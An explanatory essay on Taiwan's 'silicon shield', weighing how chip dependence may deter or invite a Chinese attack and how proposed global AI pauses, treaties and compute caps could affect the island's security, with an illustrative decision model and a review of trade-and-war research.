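# Taiwan's silicon shield and how a global AI pause would affect the island's security

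## What the silicon shield is and what an AI pause would limit

The silicon shield is the argument that China is less likely to attack Taiwan because the world depends heavily on computer chips made there. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Most of the chips come from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures processors that other firms design. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence.

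In 2025 and 2026, researchers, American politicians and the head of a leading AI company all proposed limits on AI development. A strict worldwide limit would probably reduce the number of chips bought by AI companies, whose orders now make up a large part of TSMC's business. If the silicon shield works, a pause on AI might therefore weaken it. No such pause has happened, so the evidence on its effects is indirect.

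### Who makes the chips

A logic chip carries out calculations, whereas a memory chip stores data. To make a logic chip, a factory (a "fab") uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, etches the pattern, adds material and repeats the cycle layer by layer. Manufacturers name each generation of this process in nanometres, most recently 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2. The numbers no longer match the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area. Leading-edge chips are logic chips made with the newest processes in volume production.

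Chip designers once generally owned the factories that made their chips. TSMC built its business on separating design from manufacturing. Taiwan's state-funded Industrial Technology Research Institute and the Dutch company Philips set it up in 1987 as the first dedicated foundry, a manufacturer that works only to its customers' designs, according to *‘Silicon Shield’*, a United States Institute of Peace podcast episode. Designers such as Nvidia don't have to pay for their own factories, and because TSMC sells no chips of its own, they can hand over their plans without helping a competitor.

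Chipmaking depends on companies in many countries. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* describes a division of labour in which American firms dominate chip design and the software for it, while Japanese and European firms supply much of the machinery and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. AI accelerators, which are chips designed to train or run AI models, also need high-bandwidth memory, a market that two or three companies dominate. TSMC manufactures the chips, but it could not do so for long without foreign machines, parts and software. Liu argues that Taiwan controls few of the chokepoints in the supply chain but operates its most strategically sensitive step.

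That step settled in Taiwan partly because of government policy. In the 1970s the government sent engineers to the United States to learn the trade, and it later offered science parks and tax incentives. Taiwan's lead then reinforced itself, because fabs are very expensive, experienced staff hold much of the know-how, and customers stay with a manufacturer they trust. Working habits may also matter. The news site Domino Theory repeats a remark by TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. is repaired the next day in America but at 2 a.m. in Taiwan.

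Almost every discussion of Taiwan's silicon shield cites a figure of 90%, or sometimes 92%, which covers only the most advanced logic chips. Liu takes it from the US International Trade Commission, which in 2023 credited Taiwan with about 92% of the world's production of logic chips below 10 nanometres. The Commission put Taiwan's share of world manufacturing capacity at about 21% for chips of every kind and over a third for logic chips of all generations. USIP's podcast gives Taiwan 65% of the world's semiconductors, which cannot be reconciled with 21% if both mean total output. The 65% is probably Taiwan's share of contract manufacturing alone.

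The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has published a draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It gives a similar estimate of 90%, but for TSMC's share, not Taiwan's, of the most advanced logic chips used in AI accelerators. The difference matters for the silicon shield because making leading-edge chips at TSMC's plants in Arizona reduces Taiwan's share of the market but not the company's. Scher and colleagues add that most accelerators are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The Commission's category, "below 10 nanometres", now spans several generations, so it groups the newest chips with ones that competitors can match more easily.

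### Addison's argument and the two routes

The phrase "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, an opinion piece for the *International Herald Tribune*, Addison (2000) noted that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware, behind the United States and Japan. He argued that an attack would cut off much of that supply, hurt IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, which relied on Taiwanese manufacturers, and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. In his view, the United States would therefore very probably defend the island, although it had never promised to, and China's leaders would have to consider that before they acted.

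Addison's model was the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition's stated aim was to rescue Kuwait, but Addison thought it was motivated more by oil. Addison also pointed to 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait before the island's first free presidential election and Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read the deployment as a warning against any disruption of Taiwan's exports, but offered no evidence that exports had figured in the American decision. This weakens the argument, because Washington had other reasons to act.

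The "silicon" in "silicon shield" meant something broader in 2000 than it does now. The researcher Jeremy Chiang, who has read Addison's original manuscript, told the USIP podcast that it was about Taiwan's market share in electronics, not TSMC or chipmaking. In the early 2000s, the big computer brands bought between 95% and 100% of their notebooks from Taiwanese manufacturers. Shortly before the book *Silicon Shield* appeared, Addison (2001) wrote in the *Taipei Times* of "silicon and hardware for the digital economy". The argument has since narrowed from a whole industry to leading-edge chips and largely to one firm. It also predates the AI boom by more than twenty years, so it cannot depend only on demand for AI accelerators.

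People who invoke the silicon shield today often treat two separate claims as one. On the intervention route, which is Addison's argument, China is deterred from attacking because it knows the United States would fight to protect its chip supply. On the self-harm route, China holds back because war would cut off chips and trade that its own economy needs. The self-harm route would work even if nobody came to Taiwan's aid, while the intervention route requires Beijing to believe that Washington would act but doesn't require China to buy any Taiwanese chips.

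Addison's article says very little about the self-harm route. Nearly all the losses it lists fall on American, Japanese and European companies. Its closest reference to a Chinese stake is a remark that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, was a former electronics minister whose son had invested in a Shanghai chip plant with a Taiwanese partner. Asia Times accordingly treats China's own dependence as an update to the theory. But Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, told Domino Theory that the self-harm route was more accurate in 2000, when China's technology sector needed Taiwanese help, than it is now that American export controls keep many advanced chips out of China and Beijing is trying to make its own.

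*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) gives the most careful statement of the self-harm route, which is more modest than the popular one. It separates China's reasons for wanting Taiwan from its reasons for not having invaded. On this account, China has held back for 75 years because it expected an invasion to do it more harm than good, and the chip industry has been one factor in that calculation for the last 25. Chips can therefore matter even though China wanted Taiwan long before the island made them, a fact critics often take as proof that chips are irrelevant to its plans. The industry can also be a reason to attack. China would count the fabs as a gain if it expected to capture them in working order, and some analysts describe a denial motive, in which China attacks or blockades Taiwan to cut off a rival's AI chips.

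### Taiwan's legal and diplomatic position

The intervention route matters so much in Taiwan because no treaty obliges another country to defend the island. The government of the Republic of China moved there in 1949, after the Communists won the civil war on the mainland, and the People's Republic has never ruled the island. In *Can China Conquer Taiwan?*, O'Hanlon (2000) wrote that China insists Taiwan is part of its territory and Taiwan refuses to be ruled by Beijing, which is still the case.

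The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954. It transferred diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979, and the treaty lapsed a year later. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for sales of defensive weapons to Taiwan and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist the use of force against it. The Act also declares that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be of grave concern to the United States. It does not oblige any president to fight, and American governments have generally declined to say whether they would. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage China from attacking without encouraging Taiwan to declare formal independence.

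The United States has a signed commitment to defend Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, so Taiwan's defence would depend on whether the American president at the time judged the island worth a war with a nuclear power. Addison argued that dependence on Taiwanese hardware would settle that judgement in advance. Only a few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and Liu notes that Taiwanese officials now present the chip industry as a diplomatic asset that partly makes up for the missing alliances. The lack of recognition also keeps Taiwan out of most international negotiations, and would probably keep it out of talks on a global AI treaty.

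### What a pause would limit

A frontier AI pause is an agreed halt or cap on developing the most capable AI models. Developers train a model, then run it for users, which is called inference. Both steps require large numbers of AI accelerators. Published proposals differ in which steps they would restrict, and so in how much they would reduce chip orders.

The most detailed proposal to cap large training runs is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would prohibit any run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations involved in training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and on-site inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the draft was written, took about three times the proposed limit to train. The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed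 for a given level of ability to about a third each year. People could still use existing models.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the training cap. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach it in less than three hours. Its owner could lawfully do almost no training with it and would have to use it for inference or other permitted work. The cap's effect on demand for new accelerators would therefore depend on how much inference the world wanted.

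The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include both systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both kinds of system. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place, and commit the United States to seek similar bans abroad. It has not become law, and on its own it would bind only the United States.

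A cap on total compute would reach further, since it could cover inference as well as training. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, whose members would agree limits on computation and write them into national law. The negotiators would be the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. Taiwan fits that last description better than almost anywhere else, though China might not accept its participation. A blunter way to limit total compute is to stop building data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposed halting new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

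Limits on AI accelerator production would affect Taiwan most directly. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track every new accelerator from the fab to the data centre, and plants they could not monitor would have to stop making accelerators. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also set an annual ceiling on world output, high enough to replace ageing accelerators and allow modest growth. Scher and colleagues considered but rejected a complete ban on production because they want to keep the benefits of permitted uses. Accelerators typically last only a few years, so even a tight ceiling would leave TSMC with replacement orders.

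The draft reserves the manufacture of AI accelerators for parties to the agreement, and Taiwan could hardly join as a state over China's objection. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan declares itself bound by a treaty it is not a party to and admits international inspectors. That might work, but each member of the Executive Council could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body, including a decision that monitoring at a plant was good enough for production to resume. The draft could therefore give Beijing a way to keep a Taiwanese fab shut.

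The mildest proposal would slow the use of AI to build its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace instead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wants legislation requiring a waiting period after each new frontier model before its developer may use it to improve the next. He recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in so close a race, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For a chipmaker, that delay is short, and companies could still buy accelerators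 and use them to serve customers during a waiting period.

Whether a pause would endanger Taiwan therefore depends on which proposal is adopted. A two-week wait would affect a foundry very differently from a ceiling on world chip output. It is harder to say whether a pause that cut orders for AI accelerators deeply and for years would make China more likely to attack, and whether Taiwan's government would expect this and try to stop the pause.

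## How dependence on Taiwan's chips could deter an attack or invite one

Greater dependence on Taiwan's chips strengthens the intervention and self-harm routes, but it also makes the fabs more valuable to capture and strengthens the denial motive. Most writers on the silicon shield argue from one or two of these effects. A simple model of China's decision shows how all four combine and how large each would have to be to change the outcome.

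### A model of China's decision

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. It assumes that China's leaders compare what they would expect to gain from an attack with what they would expect to lose, and that they attack if

w(r)(V + G) + D > L + rK

| Term | Meaning | Baseline | Effect of greater dependence on Taiwan's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
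| r | Chance that the United States intervenes | 0.5 | Rises, if Washington would fight for its chip supply |
| w | Chance that China takes Taiwan, equal to 0.8 − 0.5r | 0.55 | Falls, if r rises |
| V | Political value to China of ruling Taiwan | 100 | None |
| G | Value of fabs captured in working order | 5 | Rises, if China could run them |
| D | Value to China of denying chips to a rival | 10 | Rises with the rival's dependence |
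| L | China's own economic loss | 40 | Rises with China's dependence |
| K | Cost to China of fighting the United States | 60 | None |

China gets V and G only if it wins, so the model multiplies them by w. It gets D and incurs L whether it wins or loses, because the fighting would stop Taiwan's exports. It incurs K only if the United States joins in.

With the baseline numbers, China has a 55% chance of winning. Its expected gains are 0.55 × 105 + 10, or 67.75, and its expected losses are 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 70. The gains fall short by 2.25, so China does not attack. The gap is deliberately small, because if gains and losses were far apart, no plausible change in the chip trade would change China's decision.

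The result is most sensitive to r, the chance of American intervention, which appears on both sides. If r rises by one percentage point, China's expected gains fall by 0.525 and its expected losses rise by 0.6. A drop in r from 0.5 to just under 0.48 would therefore be enough to trigger an attack. The same outcome would require D to rise by more than 2.25, L to fall by more than 2.25, or G to rise by more than 4.

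Dependence raises terms on both sides of China's calculation, so it can make an attack more or less likely. Suppose an AI boom raises G to 6, D to 14 and L to 41. If it also persuades China that the chance of American intervention, r, has risen to 0.55, expected losses exceed expected gains by 4.35, and China is further from attacking than before. If r rises only to 0.51, expected gains exceed expected losses by 0.17 and China attacks. Only the expected American response differs between the two cases, since the world depends on Taiwan equally in both. A frontier AI pause would lower the same terms, and it would be just as hard to predict whether that made an attack more or less likely.

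It also matters who depends on Taiwan. American dependence raises r and D, which have opposite effects, while Chinese dependence mainly raises L, which only deters. On this reasoning, a world in which American AI companies buy most of Taiwan's best chips and Chinese companies can buy few is more dangerous than one in which both buy freely.

### Whether the United States would fight for chips

Taiwan's government is trying to raise r. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that called the island "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The State Department's reply, as Voice of America quoted it, praised the trade relationship and welcomed TSMC's spending in the United States but did not promise to defend Taiwan. The Stimson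 Center's *All-In on AI* agrees with Lin's premise that Taiwan's lead in advanced chips gives the United States a strong interest in its security.

Some American analysts think the United States should not go to war over Taiwan's chips, despite its strong interest in them. McCallion (2022) compares the cost of losing the chips with the cost of war in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. The paper cites an industry study's estimate that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe war between the United States and China would shrink the American economy by 5% to 10% and the Chinese economy by 25% to 35%. Even the low end of the American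 range comes to more than $1 trillion a year. McCallion argues that if losing the chips is too much to bear, a war that costs far more cannot be the answer. Fighting would also interrupt the chip supply that the United States was trying to protect.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the roughly $250 billion TSMC is spending on ten plants in the United States will give Americans a stake in protecting Taiwan. Goldstein likens the money to a bribe and denies that guarding TSMC's factories could justify war with a nuclear power. Some prominent Americans expect the opposite effect, according to the Stimson Center, and openly say that Taiwan's fate will stop mattering to Washington once enough chip production has moved to the United States. Onshoring might therefore raise or lower r.

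McCallion and Goldstein mainly argue about what the United States should do, whereas r reflects what Chinese leaders expect it to do. By warning Americans against a war for chips, Goldstein implicitly concedes that some are likely to want one, which gives the silicon shield theory some support. The cost comparison still matters, because Beijing can make it too and may conclude that Washington would back down.

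But the threat of intervention doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, and in the baseline an even chance is enough. Chips don't have to justify a war by themselves either. An American president would also consider Japan, the credibility of other American commitments and the fate of a democracy, and the chip supply might tip the decision if it was otherwise close. McCallion's figures are good evidence against Addison's claim that dependence on Taiwanese hardware would decide whether America intervenes, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it adds a few percentage points to r.

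McCallion also warns that efforts to raise r can backfire. New ships and missiles take years to arrive. If China's leaders see that their chance of winning is about to fall, they have a reason to attack before it does.

### Capturing the fabs, or making sure that nobody can

McKinney cites two people in China who have openly described Taiwan's chip industry as a prize. Chen Wenling, an economist who had directed a research office of China's State Council, called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC. Chen Feng, a popular columnist, described the industry as a "springboard" that could lift China out of the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich. McKinney treats the remarks as evidence that influential Chinese thinkers see the fabs as one benefit of taking Taiwan, but not as proof that the government does.

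McCallion quotes Chen Wenling as saying that China must seize TSMC if the West imposes sanctions like those it placed on Russia. McKinney's account leaves out that condition. The condition makes the remark weaker evidence that Taiwan's chips could invite an attack, because Chen was describing what to do in a crisis that had already begun and gave no reason to start one.

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) is the best-known proposal for removing the prize. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they proposed that Taiwan and the United States make victory not worth having. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States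 and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan announce in advance that it would destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Because Beijing might doubt that any Taiwanese leader would give the order, they suggested an automatic mechanism triggered by an invasion. Under their plan, the United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers, and its allies would stop selling chips to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland. They cited a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck its own iron mines to discourage a German invasion.

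In the model, this plan removes G, which widens the gap from 2.25 to 5. It would also raise L. Chinese factories made only about 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so destroying TSMC would have left much of Chinese industry short of chips during the war and for years afterwards. If that added 5 to L, the gap would reach 10. McKinney and Harris did not expect the threat to work alone, so they combined it with economic sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance, a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons, and American assurances that Washington would not support formal independence for Taiwan.

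The article was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to the trade site DatacenterDynamics. Elbridge Colby, later Donald Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy post, repeatedly supported destroying the fabs if China invaded. The article also drew several objections.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued in a reply to the article that lost chips would be a minor cost next to the war itself. Cliff (2022) agreed in *Broken Nest*, a podcast episode about the dispute. China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than $600 billion a year, or nearly 5% of its economy, and a war would probably end that trade. Cliff therefore doubted that wrecking the chip industry as well would change Beijing's calculation much, but thought that anything that raised the cost of an attack helped a little. In the model, removing G likewise takes away less than 3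 points out of nearly 68, which matters only if the decision is already close.

David Sacks, an analyst who shares a name with Trump's AI adviser, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that talk of destroying TSMC's fabs helped China. Chinese state media and China's foreign minister were already accusing Washington of secretly planning to destroy Taiwan, and the accusation could erode Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and their will to resist. Sacks also thought demolition was unnecessary because Washington could disable the fabs by cutting off American machines and support.

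The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also prefers a chip embargo, and adds that Taiwan's forces would need chips to build missiles during a war. Threatening only ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines would reduce this problem, since most weapons use older types of chips that can be made without them.

McKinney's 2024 reply focuses on the claim that China couldn't run the fabs even if it seized them. McKinney argues that telling Beijing the plants will be useless without foreign parts is almost an invitation to take them, because Chinese engineers would probably find substitutes eventually. They had already surprised many observers when China's leading foundry made a seven-nanometre chip with an older generation of lithography machine. McCallion viewed the same achievement as a slow and laborious workaround that left the foundry about four years behind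 TSMC.

These two readings are compatible. Captured fabs would be close to useless at first. An American government commission quoted by McCallion expected uncontrolled shutdowns to cause equipment damage that would take months or years to repair. Chinese engineers might get some plants running later, but by then foreign competitors would have moved on to newer processes. China would still gain many factories and perhaps some skilled staff. G is therefore probably small but not zero, and larger for a leadership prepared to wait.

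McKinney also answered Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who had objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney pointed out that an invasion would do enormous economic damage whether or not TSMC was destroyed, and Flournoy seems to assume that the United States would go on buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. If Beijing believed the United States would keep buying, the threat of lost trade would deter it less.

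By then, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) had reported a less violent method. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines if China invaded. ASML had told the Dutch government that it could do so remotely. The full report, which TechCentral republished, says that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable".

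McKinney thinks a remote shut-off is in some ways better than explosives. It would act on all the machines at almost the same time, with less risk of an accident, and the involvement of a Dutch company and government makes the threat more believable. But it works only if the signal reaches Taiwan. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect the island to the internet, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two cables that serve Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast. The satellite service Taiwan was arranging as a backup is easier to jam than its main rivals.

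Cutting the cables might save the machines from the shut-off, but EUV machines need so much maintenance that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to Bloomberg's sources. The shut-off therefore mostly makes the loss of the machines faster and more certain. McKinney judges the added deterrence to be marginal and hard to measure, which seems right.

All of these plans assume an invasion. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China takes control of the industry without one. Chinese forces begin live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027 and tell ships and aircraft to keep away. Xi Jinping, China's leader, personally assures the chipmakers' main suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, as is the fuel for the power stations that supply the fabs. If Taiwan gave in to this pressure, China could take over the plants in working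 order and avoid much of L. Explosives or a remote shut-off might not prevent this, because Taiwan and the Dutch government might never reach a point where they were willing to use them.

### Denying chips to a rival

China could also benefit if Taiwan stopped making chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, give the most detailed account of why China might want to deny those chips to the United States. They argue that the United States leads China narrowly in AI, and that its lead rests largely on Taiwanese-made chips that export controls keep out of China. A halt in Taiwan's production would therefore hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. If China's leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they might attack Taiwan partly to prevent it.

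On this account, export controls weaken the silicon shield in two ways. They lower L, because China has less to lose from a war if it can't buy the chips in peacetime, and they raise D, because the chips now go mainly to China's rival. McKinney, who wants a stronger shield, similarly objects that each new control reduces the shock that a wartime cut-off would cause in China, and that seizing Taiwan's chipmaking becomes more tempting if China's own falls short. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues more generally that states become dangerous when they expect to lose trade they need.

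Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. They reason that China has prepared for such a shock by spending as much on its own chip industry each year as the United States set aside in its entire 2022 CHIPS Act, while Western countries still depend on Taiwan. An invasion might therefore turn a Western advantage into a decisive Chinese one. They recommend building more chip factories in the West.

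If these arguments raised D from 10 to 15, China's expected gains in the model would exceed its losses by 2.75 and it would attack. But D may not be that high, because accelerators already in American data centres would keep working for several years after an invasion cut off new ones. American progress would slow at first, and China would overtake the United States only if its own factories kept improving through a war and heavy sanctions.

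China also has less drastic ways than an invasion to slow a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe options from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres, and they expect the threat of such sabotage to stop any country from bidding for AI dominance. If sabotage works, D is only the delay that an invasion would add. That delay could still be long, since the industry study McCallion cites estimated that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries.

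How much China would value the delay depends on what its leaders believe about AI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, examines when the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, might tempt a state to go to war. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit to whoever gets there first. Defense One (2025) similarly concluded that China's harassment of Taiwan looks more menacing if Beijing expects AGI within four years.

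Nobody outside China's leadership can say whether the island's chips affect China's decisions about attacking Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call the matter debatable and note that China has concentrated on applying AI in fields such as robotics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of the recent sessions of one role-playing exercise, but the players were not Chinese leaders.

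Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think China would have a reason to attack early, because an attack would do great harm to American AI now but less once the United States depends less on Taiwan. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona began making four-nanometre chips in 2025, but the chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable processor. They think the timing adds to the danger because Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

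The window argument also assumes that nothing else improves for China while it waits. Suppose onshoring reduces D from 10 to 3. If r stays at 0.5, the amount by which China's expected losses exceed its gains grows from 2.25 to 9.25, and China has missed its best chance. But if Americans also lose interest in Taiwan as the factories move, and r falls to 0.4, expected gains exceed losses by 2. A Chinese leader who foresaw this would do better to wait. Waiting would also give China time to strengthen its forces and make more of its own chips, which is why McCallion expects that China, if chips can deter it, will hold off until it no longer needs Taiwan's.

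The closing window is thus the less convincing half of the case. The denial motive is plausible, but only alongside other motives. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree. They expect politics to remain the most important consideration, and they list China's weak economy and the corruption scandals in its armed forces as reasons for Xi to avoid the risk.

### The objection that China wanted Taiwan before it made chips

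Sacks, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this debate overrates semiconductors, because China's leaders would be just as determined to rule Taiwan if it were a poor farming island, and would have accepted the economic damage before attacking. McKinney's distinction between wanting Taiwan and deciding to invade it is sound, but it doesn't show that chips have helped restrain China.

History is little help in testing the silicon shield, because for most of it China had a simpler reason not to attack. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, write that China's restraint was once "overdetermined", partly because it lacked the forces to conquer the island quickly. If w is 0.15 instead of 0.55, the model's expected gains are 25.75 against losses of 70, a gap that neither the lure of the fabs nor the denial motive could plausibly close. Much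 of the peace since Taiwan began making advanced chips is therefore hardly evidence for the shield, just as the peace before then is no evidence against it. The theory can be properly tested only once China thinks it could win. McKinney and Harris believed in 2021 that China could already take the island, while Cliff disagreed. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, ask more broadly whether supply-chain chokepoints deter war.

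Sacks's objection is more serious if it means that China values Taiwan so highly that no economic loss could matter. Doubling V to 200 in the model raises the expected gains from an attack to 122.75, against losses of 70. L would then have to more than double to prevent an attack, and losing chips could not plausibly raise it that much. But an attack would still not be worthwhile if the chance of American intervention rose to about 0.83. If V is very high, then, the economic harm China would do to itself adds very little deterrence, but the threat of American intervention could still deter an attack, and chips would contribute to that threat provided that they affect what Washington would do.

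McCallion objects that if economic losses can deter China, it will wait until it can make its own chips, and if it is willing to fight the United States for Taiwan, losing some semiconductors won't stop it. In the second case, McCallion weighs each deterrent separately, but they add up. A leader who would accept a war with the United States, or a collapse in trade, might still refuse both together. Chips can change the decision if the other considerations are closely balanced, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

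China has at times acted as though unification with Taiwan could wait. McKinney and Harris recall that Mao Zedong told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger in 1975 that the island might return in a hundred years, and that he would not want it back just then. They also point to the Communist Party's other ambitions, including making China a "great modern socialist country" by 2049, which a ruinous war would put out of reach.

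Cliff is less confident that anyone can quantify V. People, goods and money already moved fairly freely between Taiwan and the mainland when Cliff spoke in 2022, so formal unification would bring China mostly symbolic benefits. China's leaders also want to protect their own positions, and they might accept almost any losses if Taiwan seemed about to slip away permanently. A declaration of independence by Taipei could therefore suddenly raise V by more than any change in the chip trade could offset.

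## Statistical and historical evidence on trade dependence and war

Countries that trade heavily with each other fight somewhat less often than others, and trade seems to be part of the reason. The effect is weaker when one country is authoritarian, as China is. There is less historical support for the idea that countries will defend a supplier they depend on. Britain needed Southern cotton but stayed out of the American Civil War, and the pipelines that carried Russian gas through Ukraine to Europe did not protect Ukraine from invasion. The United States did fight for Kuwait, an oil exporter, but only after Iraq had invaded.

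### Whether trading partners fight less

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that trade naturally leads to peace, because buyers and sellers need each other. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, call the modern version the liberal peace hypothesis. War disrupts trade, so countries with more trade to lose have more reason to settle their disputes. The competing realist hypothesis is that trade enriches some countries faster than others, which upsets the balance of power and makes war more likely.

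In economic theory, trade can make war less likely or more likely, depending on what the countries are fighting over. In one model that Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe, two countries claim the same land. If trade raises the price of what the land produces, both have more reason to arm, and the weapons can cost them more than they gain from trading. An AI boom that made Taiwan's fabs more valuable would have a similar effect. Rivals that sell the same product to the same foreign customers also have a reason to arm, since each earns more if the other produces less. China, which wants its own advanced chip industry, could come to see Taiwan as such a rival.

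The theory is hard to test because peace also encourages trade. Many early statistical studies, including work by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, found that countries that traded more fought less, but Katherine Barbieri found the opposite. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) points out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to quarrel about, so leaving out distance can make trade appear to cause conflict.

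In Martin and colleagues' model, two governments in a dispute would both rather settle than fight. Each knows its own prospects in a war better than the other does, and exaggerates them to win concessions. Talks are most likely to fail when war would leave the two sides only slightly worse off than peace, because there are then few settlements both would accept. Trade between the two countries increases the economic loss from war and so widens the range of acceptable settlements. Trade with other countries narrows that range, because each side can then replace the other's goods more easily.

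"Make Trade Not War?", a 2008 paper by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, used data on conflicts between 1950 and 2000. It found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. The second effect was larger for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and about 30 years of growing world trade raised the risk of conflict between such a pair by around 20%. A conflict also significantly raised the cost of trade between the two sides, but not the cost of their trade with other countries. This is evidence against expecting the whole world to stop trading with China if it attacks Taiwan, although a war on that scale would be far more disruptive than most of the conflicts in the data.

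The claim that wider trade makes conflict more likely has the weaker support of the two. Lee and Pyun, in *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, found that openness to world trade also promotes peace, mainly between distant countries, while trade between the two countries matters more for neighbours. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, tried to repeat the analysis by Martin and colleagues on disputes from 1976 to 2014. Using the original four-year gap between trade and conflict, Ito found that neither effect was statistically significant, though both appeared when trade and conflict were compared in the same year. Ito also found errors in a variable that the original study used to separate cause from effect, and the method no longer worked once they were corrected.

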